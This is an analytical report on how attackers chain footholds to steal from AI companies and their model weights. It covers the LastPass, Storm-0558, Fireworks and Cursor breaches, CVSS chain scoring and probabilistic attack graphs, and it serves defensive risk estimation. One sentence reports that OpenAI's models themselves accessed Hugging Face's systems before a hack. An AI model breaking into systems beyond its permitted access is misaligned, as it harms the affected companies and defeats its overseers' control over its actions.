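The backup route costs $40,000 for each percentage point of success. Adding the engineer's account costs about $17,000 a point.

Both routes depend on the same foothold, so an analyst who treats them as entirely separate will overestimate their combined cost and the chance that at least one works. The analyst would put the cost at $1.6 million, which is much too high, and the chance at 36% (1 − 0.8²), which is slightly too high because failing to get the foothold ends both routes. The cost error matters more when the attacker has a fixed budget, because it leads the analyst to assume that the group can try only one route and has a 20% chance of success.

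Each additional route from the same foothold adds less to the attacker's chance of success. Five such routes would raise it to 46%, and no number of routes could raise it above 50%, the chance of getting the foothold. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert the defender, who might then remove the foothold.

Operations can also share costs. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a flaw allowing an attacker to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. If a state uses the flaw in 20 operations, the cost is $25,000 per operation, and using it once more costs close to nothing until someone notices and fixes it. RAND also cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants (hidden footholds in software or equipment). A state working on this scale may have a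 foothold near a company before deciding to steal from it.

RAND's scores at least partly reflect this kind of reuse, because RAND asked the experts to consider an attacker's existing infrastructure. Reuse is more of a problem for anyone who estimates risk from the market price of attacks. The scores don't capture what an attacker saves when one foothold serves several routes within the same operation, because RAND rated each vector separately.

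Criminals spread their effort in the same way. In October 2026, a ransomware group called n0n listed more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies as victims. Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*, reports that the group reached them all through the network of one company that provides IT services to the maritime industry. Breaking into any one of them directly might have taken more effort than it was worth, but the work of breaking into the supplier's network was spread over more than 40 victims.

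### LastPass: a minor breach that guided a major one

LastPass is a password manager that stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In August 2022, an intruder used a software engineer's laptop to enter the company's software development system. LastPass said that the intruder took source code, technical documents and some internal secrets, but that the system held no customer data. On 25 August, the company told customers that it had contained the incident.

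By then the intruder had already begun attacking the cloud storage that held LastPass's backups. Some of the stolen code contained encrypted credentials for the backups, and only four engineers had access to the decryption keys. The intruder exploited a flaw in media software on one engineer's home computer and captured the password to the engineer's work vault, which held the keys to the backups. The intrusion into the cloud storage ran from 12 August to 26 October, and the stolen data included copies of customers' vaults.

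LastPass says that the intruder combined information from the earlier breach, data from an unrelated company's breach, and the flaw in the media software. The intruder probably used the earlier breach mostly to learn where the backups were, what protected them, and which keys they still needed.

Neither step would have looked very serious alone. The theft of source code exposed no customer data, and a flaw in a media player on someone's home computer sounds even less relevant than the random company device that RAND's definition excludes. The flaw mattered because of who owned the computer, and an attacker who knows the target's systems is much better placed to pick the right person.

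The footholds also lasted for different lengths of time. LastPass could replace its stolen secrets, but it could not take back the intruder's knowledge of its systems or the copied vaults. Anyone with a copy of a vault can keep guessing the customer's master password indefinitely, so this intrusion led to others against LastPass's customers.

### Storm-0558: two weaknesses that mattered together

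In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. In a 2024 report, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel set up to examine major incidents, linked the group to China.

The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems accept a login token if the right key has signed it, so whoever holds the key can forge tokens and needs no password. This key was for consumer accounts only and should not have worked on government and company email. But Microsoft's email service accepted it for those accounts too, because of a flaw in how the service checked tokens. The Board found that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

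RAND's list has a separate vector for each half of this intrusion, one for secret material that undermines a protocol and one for flaws in the code that controls access. For a spy interested in government email, either half was almost useless without the other, because the key by itself opened only consumer accounts and exploiting the flaw required a key.

This differs from the example of the administrator's account because stealing the key made the flaw worth finding without making it easier to find. Someone reviewing the flaw in isolation could reasonably have given it a low priority, assuming Microsoft's keys were secure, and someone reviewing the key could have pointed out that it covered only consumers.

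The key still worked seven years after Microsoft created it, which shows how long a trusted identity can last. The forged tokens were also hard to detect, because a token with a valid signature looks like an ordinary login. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, whose staff had noticed unusual access in their email logs.

It is unknown how the group got the key. Microsoft told the Board that it suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion by the same group, but it had no specific evidence of one. The incident is still good evidence that two weaknesses can be far more dangerous in combination, but it is of little use for understanding how an earlier foothold might have led to the key.

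### Fireworks: two breaches in a month

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered someone was using its internal credentials to reach secrets customers had stored with it, including access keys for other services. On 24 October an intruder got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider that hosted them, and ran an unauthorised program that exposed more customer data.

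The reports don't establish that the earlier breach helped the later one. Fireworks has linked a criminal group to the breach it found on 6 October but did not say who was behind the later one, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the two as stages of a single intrusion, but traces the later stage to the security failure at the cloud provider and not to anything taken earlier. The company's notice, as Greig quotes it, refers to "the unauthorized third party" in the later breach, which could mean the same group or whoever was responsible.

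The timing suggests that the two breaches may be linked. If a company like this averaged one serious breach a year, at random times, the chance of another within 18 days would be only about 5%. But with thousands of technology companies, a few will have two unrelated breaches close together, and those make the news. A common cause is also possible, since a company that holds so many other companies' keys attracts more than one thief. Evidence that the intruder used a credential from the earlier breach at the cloud provider, or on the development machines, would show that the first breach helped the intruder carry out the second.

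The link between steps is much clearer within the earlier breach. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October. On 7 October, someone used Fireworks' credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud storage area that Uber had built for the company. Uber heard about the problem only on 9 October, and says that the credentials were valid and its alerts never fired. Breaking into Uber from outside is presumably hard, but logging in as a supplier that already had access took a single stolen identity, which still worked the day after the supplier discovered the theft.

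It also took weeks to establish what the intruders had reached. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), on 2 November Fireworks told Notion, a workplace software company, about exposed data that turned out to be synthetic test data. On 6 November it warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set, which included transcripts of customers' AI chats. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into those chats. Until they did, an intruder who had read the transcripts might have had working credentials that their owners didn't know were stolen.

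The intruders also reached incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks mainly serves open models, whose weights anyone can download, so these were presumably customers' own modified versions and not a leading developer's secret weights.

### Cursor: from one AI supplier to another

The clearest chain of 2026 began with a key taken from Fireworks and ended with malicious software on the marketplace of another AI company, Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces it step by step:

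| What the attacker used | What it yielded | How it might have looked alone |
|---|---|---|
| An access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Records of AI coding sessions, mostly from 2025, in a read-only storage area | A leak of old training data |
| Passwords or keys left in a few of those records | Entry to some of the online software tools that Cursor's staff used | A handful of careless pastes by users |
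| Access to those tools | Archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials | A leak of business data, with no access to the product |
| A credential found in the internal data | Control over copies of software that the marketplace handed out | Serious |

On 29 October the attacker replaced copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with a malicious version. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

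A reviewer who rated the first step in advance would have seen a key that gave read-only access to one storage area. The reviewer could not easily have seen how this step would contribute directly to reaching the target, as RAND's definition requires. The records were not supposed to contain passwords. They did expose credentials for fewer than 0.01% of customers, and the attacker needed only a few that worked.

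The credentials may also have been old. Most of the records dated from 2025, so the password in a typical record had gone unchanged for at least nine months. According to Cursor, it discovered the intruder and began revoking credentials before the attack on the marketplace. If that order is right, the attacker still had at least one working credential after the clean-up began. Revoking the Fireworks key would not have been enough by then, because the attacker no longer needed it.

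However, the chain stopped before it reached the code Cursor ships to customers. Cursor keeps that code in a separate system, and the intrusion exposed no keys for signing official releases. In the terms of the worked example, the footholds barely changed the chance of tampering with Cursor itself. This may be the most useful part for a developer guarding weights, because Cursor failed to prevent several footholds, but the separation made them useless for the most damaging step.

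Other 2026 breaches followed a similar pattern. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a hacker compromised Context.ai, an AI tool for automating office work, and used it to log in to the Google account of an employee at Vercel, which hosts web applications. Vercel (2026) confirmed that the intruder had reached some of its internal systems, and closed the incident in October, six months after disclosing it. Braintrust, which helps companies test AI applications, warned customers in May that intruders might have taken their stored keys. According to SecurityWeek, at least one customer was affected and three more reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI services, though this doesn't prove that anyone used stolen keys.

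AI models, as well as human attackers, can get into an AI company's systems. OpenAI's own models did so at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Why incidents can't supply the probabilities

The 60% and the 5% in the worked example can't be estimated from published incidents, because those are a selected sample of successes. Suppose the press reports 20 cases in which a stolen credential opened another company's systems. The success rate would be 67% if attackers had tried 30 such credentials, but less than 1% if they had tried 3,000. Readers couldn't tell from the news which rate was right, because failed attempts are rarely reported.

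In any completed two-step intrusion, one step follows the other even if the two were independent, so the sequence alone doesn't show that the first step helped the second. The LastPass and Cursor accounts are stronger evidence because each company traced particular stolen material from one step to the next. They show that such links exist and can be decisive, but not how often a foothold leads to a further step.

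The companies also write much of this history themselves. Cursor opens its account by saying the attack started at Fireworks. That is accurate as far as anyone knows, but a company has an obvious interest in starting the story at its supplier. To its credit, Cursor also says the incident involved data it had stored and shared and credentials it had issued.

The public record can also hide risk because most well-resourced state operations stay secret, so it contains few intrusions by the attackers who are best at combining steps. Criminals who wanted money quickly and didn't mind being noticed carried out most of the 2026 cases. A state that wanted a developer's weights could hold a foothold for months before using it. To estimate how much such a foothold helps an attacker, a developer would need records of footholds that failed as well as those that succeeded, and companies rarely publish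 either before the damage is done.

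## How do other security scoring systems treat chained attacks?

Engineers who score software flaws or the security of smart cards and cars also lack records of failed attacks. When an attack combines several weaknesses, some of their systems rate each weakness separately, as RAND does, while others rate the complete path.

### Scoring one flaw at a time

The best-known system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores the severity of a single software flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 or more counts as high, and 9.0 or more as critical. Many companies use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first, so a low-scoring flaw may wait a long time. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study of security incidents, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited. The median time to a full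 fix was 43 days.

The CVSS base score depends on two sets of ratings. One covers how hard the flaw is to exploit, including whether an attacker needs an account or a user's help. The other covers the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, explains in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) how a working group turned these ratings into numbers. The group sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and ranked the sets from those comparisons with Elo, the method used for chess players. A score of 8 therefore shows where a vulnerability ranks by severity. It doesn't mean a probability of 80%, or twice the danger of a 4. FIRST warns against using the basic score alone to assess risk.

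### From ignoring chains to scoring them

In *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, which covers the 2007 release, Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky told scorers that "each vulnerability should be scored independently", ignoring any interaction between flaws. There is a decent case for this, because a flaw's base score has to apply to every machine that has the flaw, and the scorer can't know what other flaws each machine has.

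FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* and its guide to version 4.0 both include a section on chaining. The version 4.0 guide still states that "CVSS is designed to classify and rate individual vulnerabilities", but FIRST allows analysts to score a chain as a whole if an attacker can exploit one flaw only after meeting some other condition, such as exploiting another flaw first. The analyst combines "the least-restrictive Exploitability metrics" with "the most-impactful Impact metrics", that is, the easiest conditions and the worst damage found in the chain.

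In FIRST's example, flaw A lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine do serious damage to it. Flaw B lets a remote attacker without an account run code on the machine and do limited damage, but only if a user there takes some action. The attacker can exploit B and then A, so the chain is scored on B's conditions and A's damage.

The example doesn't quite follow the rule. Flaw A needs no help from a user, so picking the least restrictive rating on every point would give a chain that needs no help either. That would be wrong, because the attacker has to start with B, which does need a user's help. FIRST's answer keeps that requirement and in effect takes all the conditions from B.

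This works when the later steps are easy. If exploiting A took rare skill, taking all the conditions from B would leave that out, and the chain would score the same as an attack that is easy throughout. The length of the chain doesn't affect the score either, so ten steps can score the same as two. A chain score can therefore make an attack look easier than it is, though scoring the flaws separately can miss the attack altogether.

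Chain scores also depend on the analyst noticing which flaws combine, and FIRST describes them as guidance, not a formal metric. It tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can reach. If a flaw makes a web server reveal its administrator's password, for example, they should count only the password's disclosure unless they know the attacker has somewhere to use it. This keeps speculation out of the scores but leaves out most of what makes a stolen password valuable. An analyst following this rule would probably have rated the first step of the Cursor intrusion as a leak of old records.

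### The Palo Alto Networks pair

In November 2024, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PAN-OS, the software that runs Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS* and Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-9474 PAN-OS* give the details:

| | CVE-2024-0012 | CVE-2024-9474 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Network access to the management page, but no account | Access to the management page as an administrator |
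| What the attacker gains | Administrator control of the firewall | Root privileges, the highest level of control over its software |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 9.3 (critical) | 6.9 (medium) |
| Score if only trusted addresses can reach the page | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The first flaw makes anyone who can reach the page an administrator, and an attacker has to be an administrator to use the second. On its own, the second flaw looks modest because of that requirement, since an administrator can already do a lot of harm. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU100596 Improper authentication in Palo Alto PAN-OS* (2024) reports that attackers were using the two together.

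FIRST's rule treats the chain as exploitable without an account, like the first flaw, and gives it the worst damage ratings of either flaw. The first flaw already has the top rating for damage to the firewall's confidentiality, integrity and availability, so adding the second doesn't raise the score, and the chain gets 9.3. That is a much better guide to the second flaw's importance than its own score of 6.9. However, it doesn't distinguish an attacker who has both flaws, and therefore root privileges, from one who has only the first.

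Palo Alto Networks rated the second flaw's severity as medium but flagged its urgency as "highest", using a separate label that doesn't affect the score. The severity rating also depends on the version of CVSS. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-9474* (2024), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists the flaw at 6.9 (medium) under version 4.0 and 7.2 (high) under version 3. A company that immediately fixed only high and critical flaws would have fixed this one straight away under version 3 but not under version 4.0.

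In this case the lower score probably did little harm, because the main updates for versions 10.2 to 11.2 fixed both flaws. Firewalls running version 10.1 had only the second flaw, so this chain was impossible on them, and 6.9 was a fair score unless the attacker could become an administrator some other way, such as with a stolen password. A chain's score therefore applies only to systems that have every flaw in the chain.

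In the last row of the table, Palo Alto Networks cuts the first flaw's score from 9.3 to 5.9 if the owner lets only a single trusted machine reach the management page. The lower score is reasonable for an attacker who is still outside, but an intruder who has already taken over the trusted machine as a foothold can use the flaw as easily as if the restriction didn't exist.

Each CVSS score comes with the ratings used to calculate it, which RAND's table leaves out, so anyone can see that the second flaw requires administrator access and check whether another flaw provides it.

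### Adding up the effort for a complete attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, take a different approach. An evaluator considers everything an attacker would need to carry out an attack from start to finish, and gives points for five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (more than six months) |
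| Expertise | 0 (a layperson) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public information) | 11 (secrets that very few people hold) |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom-built equipment) |

The total is the "attack potential" that the attack requires. Up to 9 points is basic, 10–13 is enhanced-basic, 14–19 is moderate, 20–24 is high, and 25 or more is beyond high.

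Rating the complete attack avoids counting shared requirements twice. Suppose an attack has two steps, and each takes a month (4 points), an expert (6), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). Each step scores 15, and adding them gives 30, which is rated "beyond high". But the same expert can carry out both steps with the same equipment. The complete attack takes two months (7 points), so its total is only 18 (7 + 6 + 1 + 4), which is rated "moderate".

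The total can also exceed the hardest step's score. If one step needs only an expert (6 points) and the other only sensitive design information (7), each step is rated basic. An attacker who needs both faces a total of 13, which is enhanced-basic, whereas rating the attack by its hardest step would give basic.

Adding points doesn't produce a probability. An attack that takes a layperson more than six months, but needs nothing else out of the ordinary, scores 19, and so does one that takes a team of experts from several fields only a day but requires closely held secrets. A government willing to wait might find the first attack trivial, and an insider might already have the secrets for the second. The total measures what an attacker has to put in, but gives little indication of how often that effort succeeds or whether anyone would make it.

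### Taking the easiest path

Analysts using ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for road vehicle cybersecurity, also rate complete paths. An analyst starts with a threat, such as someone disabling a car's brakes remotely, and works out the sequences of actions that could cause it. The analyst then rates the feasibility of each sequence, called an attack path, as very low, low, medium or high. The rating can use the same five factors as the Common Criteria or the CVSS ratings for how hard a flaw is to exploit, among other methods.

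When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard leaves open how to combine them, but its example gives the threat the rating of its most feasible path. Common Criteria evaluators similarly keep the lowest total when there are several ways to carry out an attack.

Rating a car by its most feasible attack path is a sensible way to find the weakest point, and it suits an attacker who can make only one attempt and knows which path is best. But it ignores the number of paths. If each path has a 20% chance of success, a car with ten independent paths has an 89% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8¹⁰), yet it gets the same rating as a car with one path.

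The easiest path gives only the lower Fréchet bound on the chance that some path works, so if the path ratings are right, the rule can understate that chance but can't overstate it. The rating can also miss a defender's partial progress. Closing nine of the ten paths might cut the risk from 89% to 20% without changing the rating.

### What breach records add

None of these systems uses data on how often attackers combine techniques. Verizon has a large collection of breaches that could help. Its 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, with victims in 145 countries. One analysis in the report, "The paths of privilege escalation", examines how intruders turn limited access into more powerful access. According to XM Cyber's *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get In*, this was the first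 time in the report's 19 years that Verizon had mapped the routes attackers take after getting in. XM Cyber, which sells software for mapping such paths, concludes that companies should look for choke points where one fix closes dozens of paths. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the advice is consistent with the arithmetic of shared footholds.

Verizon's figures for government bodies give a direct but rough measure of how often techniques occur together. Among 661 breaches that involved hacking, 82% included exploiting a software flaw and 59% included using stolen credentials. These add up to 141%, so at least 41% of the breaches involved both, and at most 59% did. If the two techniques were independent within this group, the figure would be 48%. Evading defences also appeared in 64% of the breaches.

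The same data suggest that intruders often use stolen credentials after getting in some other way. Credential abuse was the way in for only 8% of government breaches. Even if that percentage applied to all 2,410, it would be 193 breaches, whereas 59% of 661 is 390. Across all industries, stolen credentials were the way in for 13% of breaches, compared with 31% for software flaws, so a company that ranked techniques by how often they give attackers initial access would put stolen credentials well down the list.

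Verizon warns that its government data comes from only a few contributors, which makes the results more prone to bias. The overlap also doesn't show which technique came first, or whether one enabled the other. An intruder might exploit a flaw to steal a password, or use a stolen password to reach a vulnerable machine. The two sequences call for different defences but would produce the same percentages.

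## How do attack graphs calculate the chance that any route succeeds?

An attack graph is a diagram showing which steps in an intrusion make others possible. If an analyst also knows how likely each step is to work, they can use the graph to calculate the composite likelihood, which is the chance that at least one complete route succeeds.

### Conditions and steps

A condition in an attack graph is something the attacker may gain, such as an engineer's password or a connection to a particular server. A step is an action that needs certain conditions and produces a new one.

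Each step in an attack graph is an AND node, because the attacker needs every condition that leads into it. For example, copying a developer's weights might take both an engineer's password and a connection to the weight server. Each condition is an OR node, because any one of the steps that lead to it is enough. The attacker might get the password either by tricking the engineer or by finding it in an old file.

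Every step has a conditional probability p, the chance that it works once the attacker has everything it needs. The attacker's starting position has a probability of 100%, and the analyst works forward from there. If the nodes leading into each step or condition are independent, two rules are enough:

- P(step) = p × P(condition 1) × P(condition 2) × …
- P(condition) = 1 − (1 − P(step 1)) × (1 − P(step 2)) × …

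If tricking the engineer works 30% of the time and searching old files works 20% of the time, the attacker has a 44% chance of getting the password (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). If they also have a 50% chance of getting the connection, and copying works 90% of the time once they have both the password and the connection, the chance of theft is about 20% (0.9 × 0.44 × 0.5).

An analyst can't simply copy RAND's ratings onto the steps, because those already allow for attacks that must come first.

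Some tools draw a node for every combination of conditions the attacker might hold. Callahan, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *FASHION*, note that such graphs grow exponentially, so they require too much computation for even moderate networks. Twenty conditions give more than a million combinations. Most tools therefore list each condition once and assume the attacker never loses anything they have gained. That assumption makes the estimate too high if the company is good at finding intruders and revoking stolen passwords.

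### A network with three flaws

Singhal and Ou (2011) analyze a small company network in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They use MulVAL, a program that builds attack graphs from vulnerability scans and firewall rules. Anyone on the internet can reach the web server, but only the web server and the staff's workstations can reach the company's database. The web server, workstations and database each have one known flaw.

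| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Exploit the web server's flaw | 20% |
| Get an employee to open a malicious website | 80% |
| Catch an employee visiting the company's own website, after taking over the web server | 50% |
| Exploit the browser flaw on a workstation, once an employee has opened a malicious page | 90% |
| Exploit the database's flaw, from the web server or a workstation | 60% |

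The attacker has a 20% chance of compromising the web server. An employee has an 80% chance of opening a malicious page on the attacker's website and a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5) of opening one on the company's own. The chance of at least one of these is 82% (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), so the attacker has a 74% chance (0.9 × 0.82) of taking over a workstation.

To attack the database, the intruder needs the web server or a workstation. The web server exploit fails 80% of the time and the attack through a malicious website fails 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), so both fail 22.4% of the time (0.8 × 0.28). The intruder therefore has a 77.6% chance of getting at least one of the two machines and a 47% chance of reaching the database (0.6 × 0.776). Moving from the web server to a workstation doesn't raise this chance, because an intruder who holds the web server can already attack the database.

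The graph also shows what each possible fix would achieve:

| Target | No change | Patch web server | Patch database | Patch workstations | Block workstations from database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Workstations | 74% | 72% | 74% | 0% | 74% |
| Database | 47% | 43% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

(Singhal and Ou print 74% for the workstations after patching the web server, but their inputs give 72%. That is also the figure in Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, who developed the method and use the same network.)

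In an earlier version of the network without the workstations, the database's risk is 12%. Adding the workstations roughly quadruples that risk, although the database is unchanged and its flaw has a CVSS score of 8.5 in both versions. If a company can't take its database offline to patch it, the table shows that patching the workstations is a good substitute, but patching the web server is not.

### Routes that share a prerequisite

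The two propagation rules fail when routes depend on the same earlier step. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of gaining a foothold in a developer's network. With the foothold, they have an independent 50% chance of breaking into each of two servers. Each server holds a copy of the weights, so breaking into either is enough.

Each route has a 15% chance of success (0.3 × 0.5). If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 27.8% (1 − 0.85²). The true figure is 22.5% (0.3 × (1 − 0.5²)), because both routes fail if the attacker doesn't gain the foothold.

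If one server instead holds the encrypted weights and the other holds the key, the attacker needs both. The true chance of success is then 7.5% (0.3 × 0.5²), more than three times the 2.3% (0.15²) that the same shortcut gives.

The shortcut is wrong by 5.25 percentage points in both cases. If f is the chance of the foothold, and a and b are the chances of the onward steps, the size of the error is:

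f × (1 − f) × a × b

The shortcut overstates the chance of reaching at least one server and understates the chance of reaching both, each by this amount. With two routes, its estimate for reaching at least one is always less than twice the true figure. Its estimate for reaching both is too low by a factor of 1/f, so if the foothold has a 1% chance, the estimate is 100 times too low.

The overstatement grows with the number of routes. In an example from Homer and colleagues, the attacker must first succeed at one exploit and can then try any of five others. Each of the six exploits has a 50% chance of success. The true chance of reaching the goal is 48%, but treating the five routes as independent gives 76%.

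Homer and colleagues correct the error by conditioning on the shared step, treating its success and failure as separate cases. If the foothold succeeds (30%), the attacker fails at both servers a quarter of the time. If it fails (70%), the attacker always fails at both. The chance of reaching neither server is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 77.5%, so the chance of reaching at least one is 22.5%.

With several shared nodes, the calculation covers every combination of success and failure among them. If D is one such combination, the chance that nodes n₁ to nₖ all succeed is:

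P(n₁, …, nₖ) = Σ P(D) × P(n₁ given D) × … × P(nₖ given D)

The sum covers all the combinations. The shared nodes must account for all the dependence between the other nodes, a property statisticians call d-separation. Homer and colleagues look for shared nodes only where the graph branches, but the work can still grow quickly. Ten shared nodes give up to 1,024 combinations, and 30 can give more than a billion. On test networks where the deepest target was three subnets (sections of the network) away, their program took 3 seconds with 10 groups of similar machines in each subnet and nearly 47 minutes with 100.

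### Faster calculations with Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of its parents, the nodes that lead directly into it. An attack graph without cycles fits this form, so analysts can use algorithms that statisticians developed for other purposes.

These algorithms are necessary because brute force soon becomes impossible. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, calculate that a full table for 40 nodes would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory. They compare two exact methods that avoid building it:

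- Variable elimination removes one node at a time by adding up the cases in which the attacker does and doesn't reach it. It starts again for each node whose probability the analyst wants.
- The junction tree method groups overlapping nodes into clusters and passes results between the clusters, so a single run gives every node's probability.

On random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two parents each, variable elimination took almost 1,000 seconds and the junction tree took less than one. This comparison somewhat overstates the junction tree's advantage, because variable elimination removed nodes in a random order while the junction tree used a carefully chosen one.

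The junction tree also becomes impractical on densely connected graphs. In *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016), a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could handle only 120 nodes when each had up to three parents. The paper also tested loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange estimates until the numbers settle. This took about 60 seconds for 3,000 nodes. On random graphs small enough to check against exact answers, the typical error was below three percentage points in most tests. An error of that size matters little for a machine with a 50% chance of being compromised, but it could exceed the true risk for a well-defended weight server if that risk is 1%.

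Analysts can also use these methods during an intrusion. In the example with two servers, each has a 15% chance of being compromised before the attack begins. If the defender finds that the attacker has broken into one, the attacker must have the foothold, so the chance for the other rises to 50%. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that the junction tree could make such an update in less than a second on graphs divided into small clusters, as many company networks are.

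### Cycles

Bayesian networks can't contain cycles, but attack graphs often do, because attackers can move between machines in either direction. In Singhal and Ou's network, an intruder can use the web server to infect a workstation and can also attack the web server from a workstation.

Suppose an outsider has a 20% chance of breaking into each of two machines, A and B, and an intruder on either one has a 50% chance of reaching the other. The attacker can get into A directly or through B, so the true chance for A is 28% (1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5)). If an analyst applies the OR rule to A and B in turn until the numbers settle, both end up at 33%. That is too high because B's figure includes break-ins that came through A, and the calculation counts them again as a way into A.

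One common solution is to delete a link from each cycle. Deleting the link from B to A gives A a 20% chance of being reached, which is too low because some attackers would reach B first and then move to A. Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020) add in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* that missing links confuse anyone who reads the graph to trace an attack.

Homer and colleagues keep all the links but count only routes that never visit the same node twice. This loses no real routes, because an attacker gains nothing new by returning to a node. Matthews and colleagues work backwards from each node and stop whenever they return to one they have already visited. Their program handled 15,000 nodes in about 155 minutes, even when every condition and step was part of a cycle. To gain this speed, they give up some accuracy by multiplying separate probabilities instead of conditioning on shared nodes.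 On graphs of 2 to 26 nodes without cycles, the results differed from the exact ones by about one percentage point on average.

These node counts are hard to translate into company sizes. Matthews and colleagues estimate that 300 machines with five flaws each would produce about 6,000 nodes, while Muñoz-González and colleagues expect a graph of hundreds of nodes to cover thousands of machines. The number of nodes depends largely on whether the analyst groups similar machines together.

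### Causes the graph leaves out

Conditioning corrects for shared steps in the graph but can't correct for common causes the graph omits, such as the attacker's skill with a particular program.

Homer and colleagues encountered this problem on servers at Kansas State University. One server had 67 known flaws, 62 of them in the Firefox browser, and the method gave it a 99% chance of compromise. Another had four flaws in two programs and was given an 89% chance. The system administrator objected that ten flaws in one program are less dangerous than ten flaws in ten programs, because an attacker who lacks the skill to exploit one flaw in a program will probably fail at the others in it.

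Homer and colleagues then added a node for the attacker's ability to exploit each program, and the figures fell to 98% and 73%. The same change raises the estimate for a chain. If an attacker has a 60% chance of exploiting a flaw and has to exploit it on two machines, the original graph gives a 36% chance of succeeding on both. But someone who has done it once can almost certainly do it again, so the true chance is close to 60%.

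The administrator still didn't accept the new figures as a reason to patch. Most of the flaws were in programs that people rarely open on a server, but the calculation assumed an 80% chance that someone would open them.

Differences in attackers' general skill need a similar correction. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that all attackers are equally skilled, but suggest that analysts could use different probabilities for different types of attacker. Running the graph once for each type and averaging the results would avoid the error in the earlier two-barrier example.

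### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts often take a step's probability from the CVSS score of the flaw it exploits, or from one of the ratings behind the score. CVSS wasn't designed for this, and there is no agreed way to convert it. The choice matters a great deal even for a simple chain, such as exploiting the web server's flaw and then the database's in Singhal and Ou's network:

| Conversion | Web server flaw | Database flaw | Both |
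|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and Ou: high, medium or low complexity becomes 20%, 60% or 90% | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Matthews and colleagues: high, medium or low complexity becomes 35%, 61% or 71% | 35% | 61% | 21% |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues (2016): whole score divided by ten | 76% | 85% | 65% |

None of these conversions depends on who is attacking, so an amateur and a top-priority state operation get the same probability.

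An attack graph can be useful for choosing between defences even when its percentages are wrong, because rankings are less sensitive to the conversion. With the figures from Matthews and colleagues, and the same assumptions about employees, the database's overall risk is 44%. Patching the workstations cuts it to 21% and patching the web server to 35%, so the workstations are still the better choice. Callahan and colleagues replace the full calculation with a quick approximation, which averages the damage an attacker could do if every exploit worked and the risk from the single most likely path. In all their test cases, it ranked network designs in the same order as a full probability calculation.

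Graphs built from vulnerability scans contain only known flaws, which is a more serious problem for estimating the risk to model weights. In Singhal and Ou's table, patching the database cuts its risk to zero, which is hardly credible if a capable state wants its contents. Muñoz-González and colleagues leave out zero-days, social engineering and insiders, although RAND gives state operations its top score for both zero-days and social engineering. An analyst can add nodes for these vectors but has to estimate their probabilities some other way, as Singhal and Ou did for employees who open malicious websites.

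The usual calculation also assumes, as Homer and colleagues do, a dedicated attacker who tries every path in the graph, which raises the estimate. A criminal group with $1 million may be able to afford only a few paths.

### Tests against real attackers

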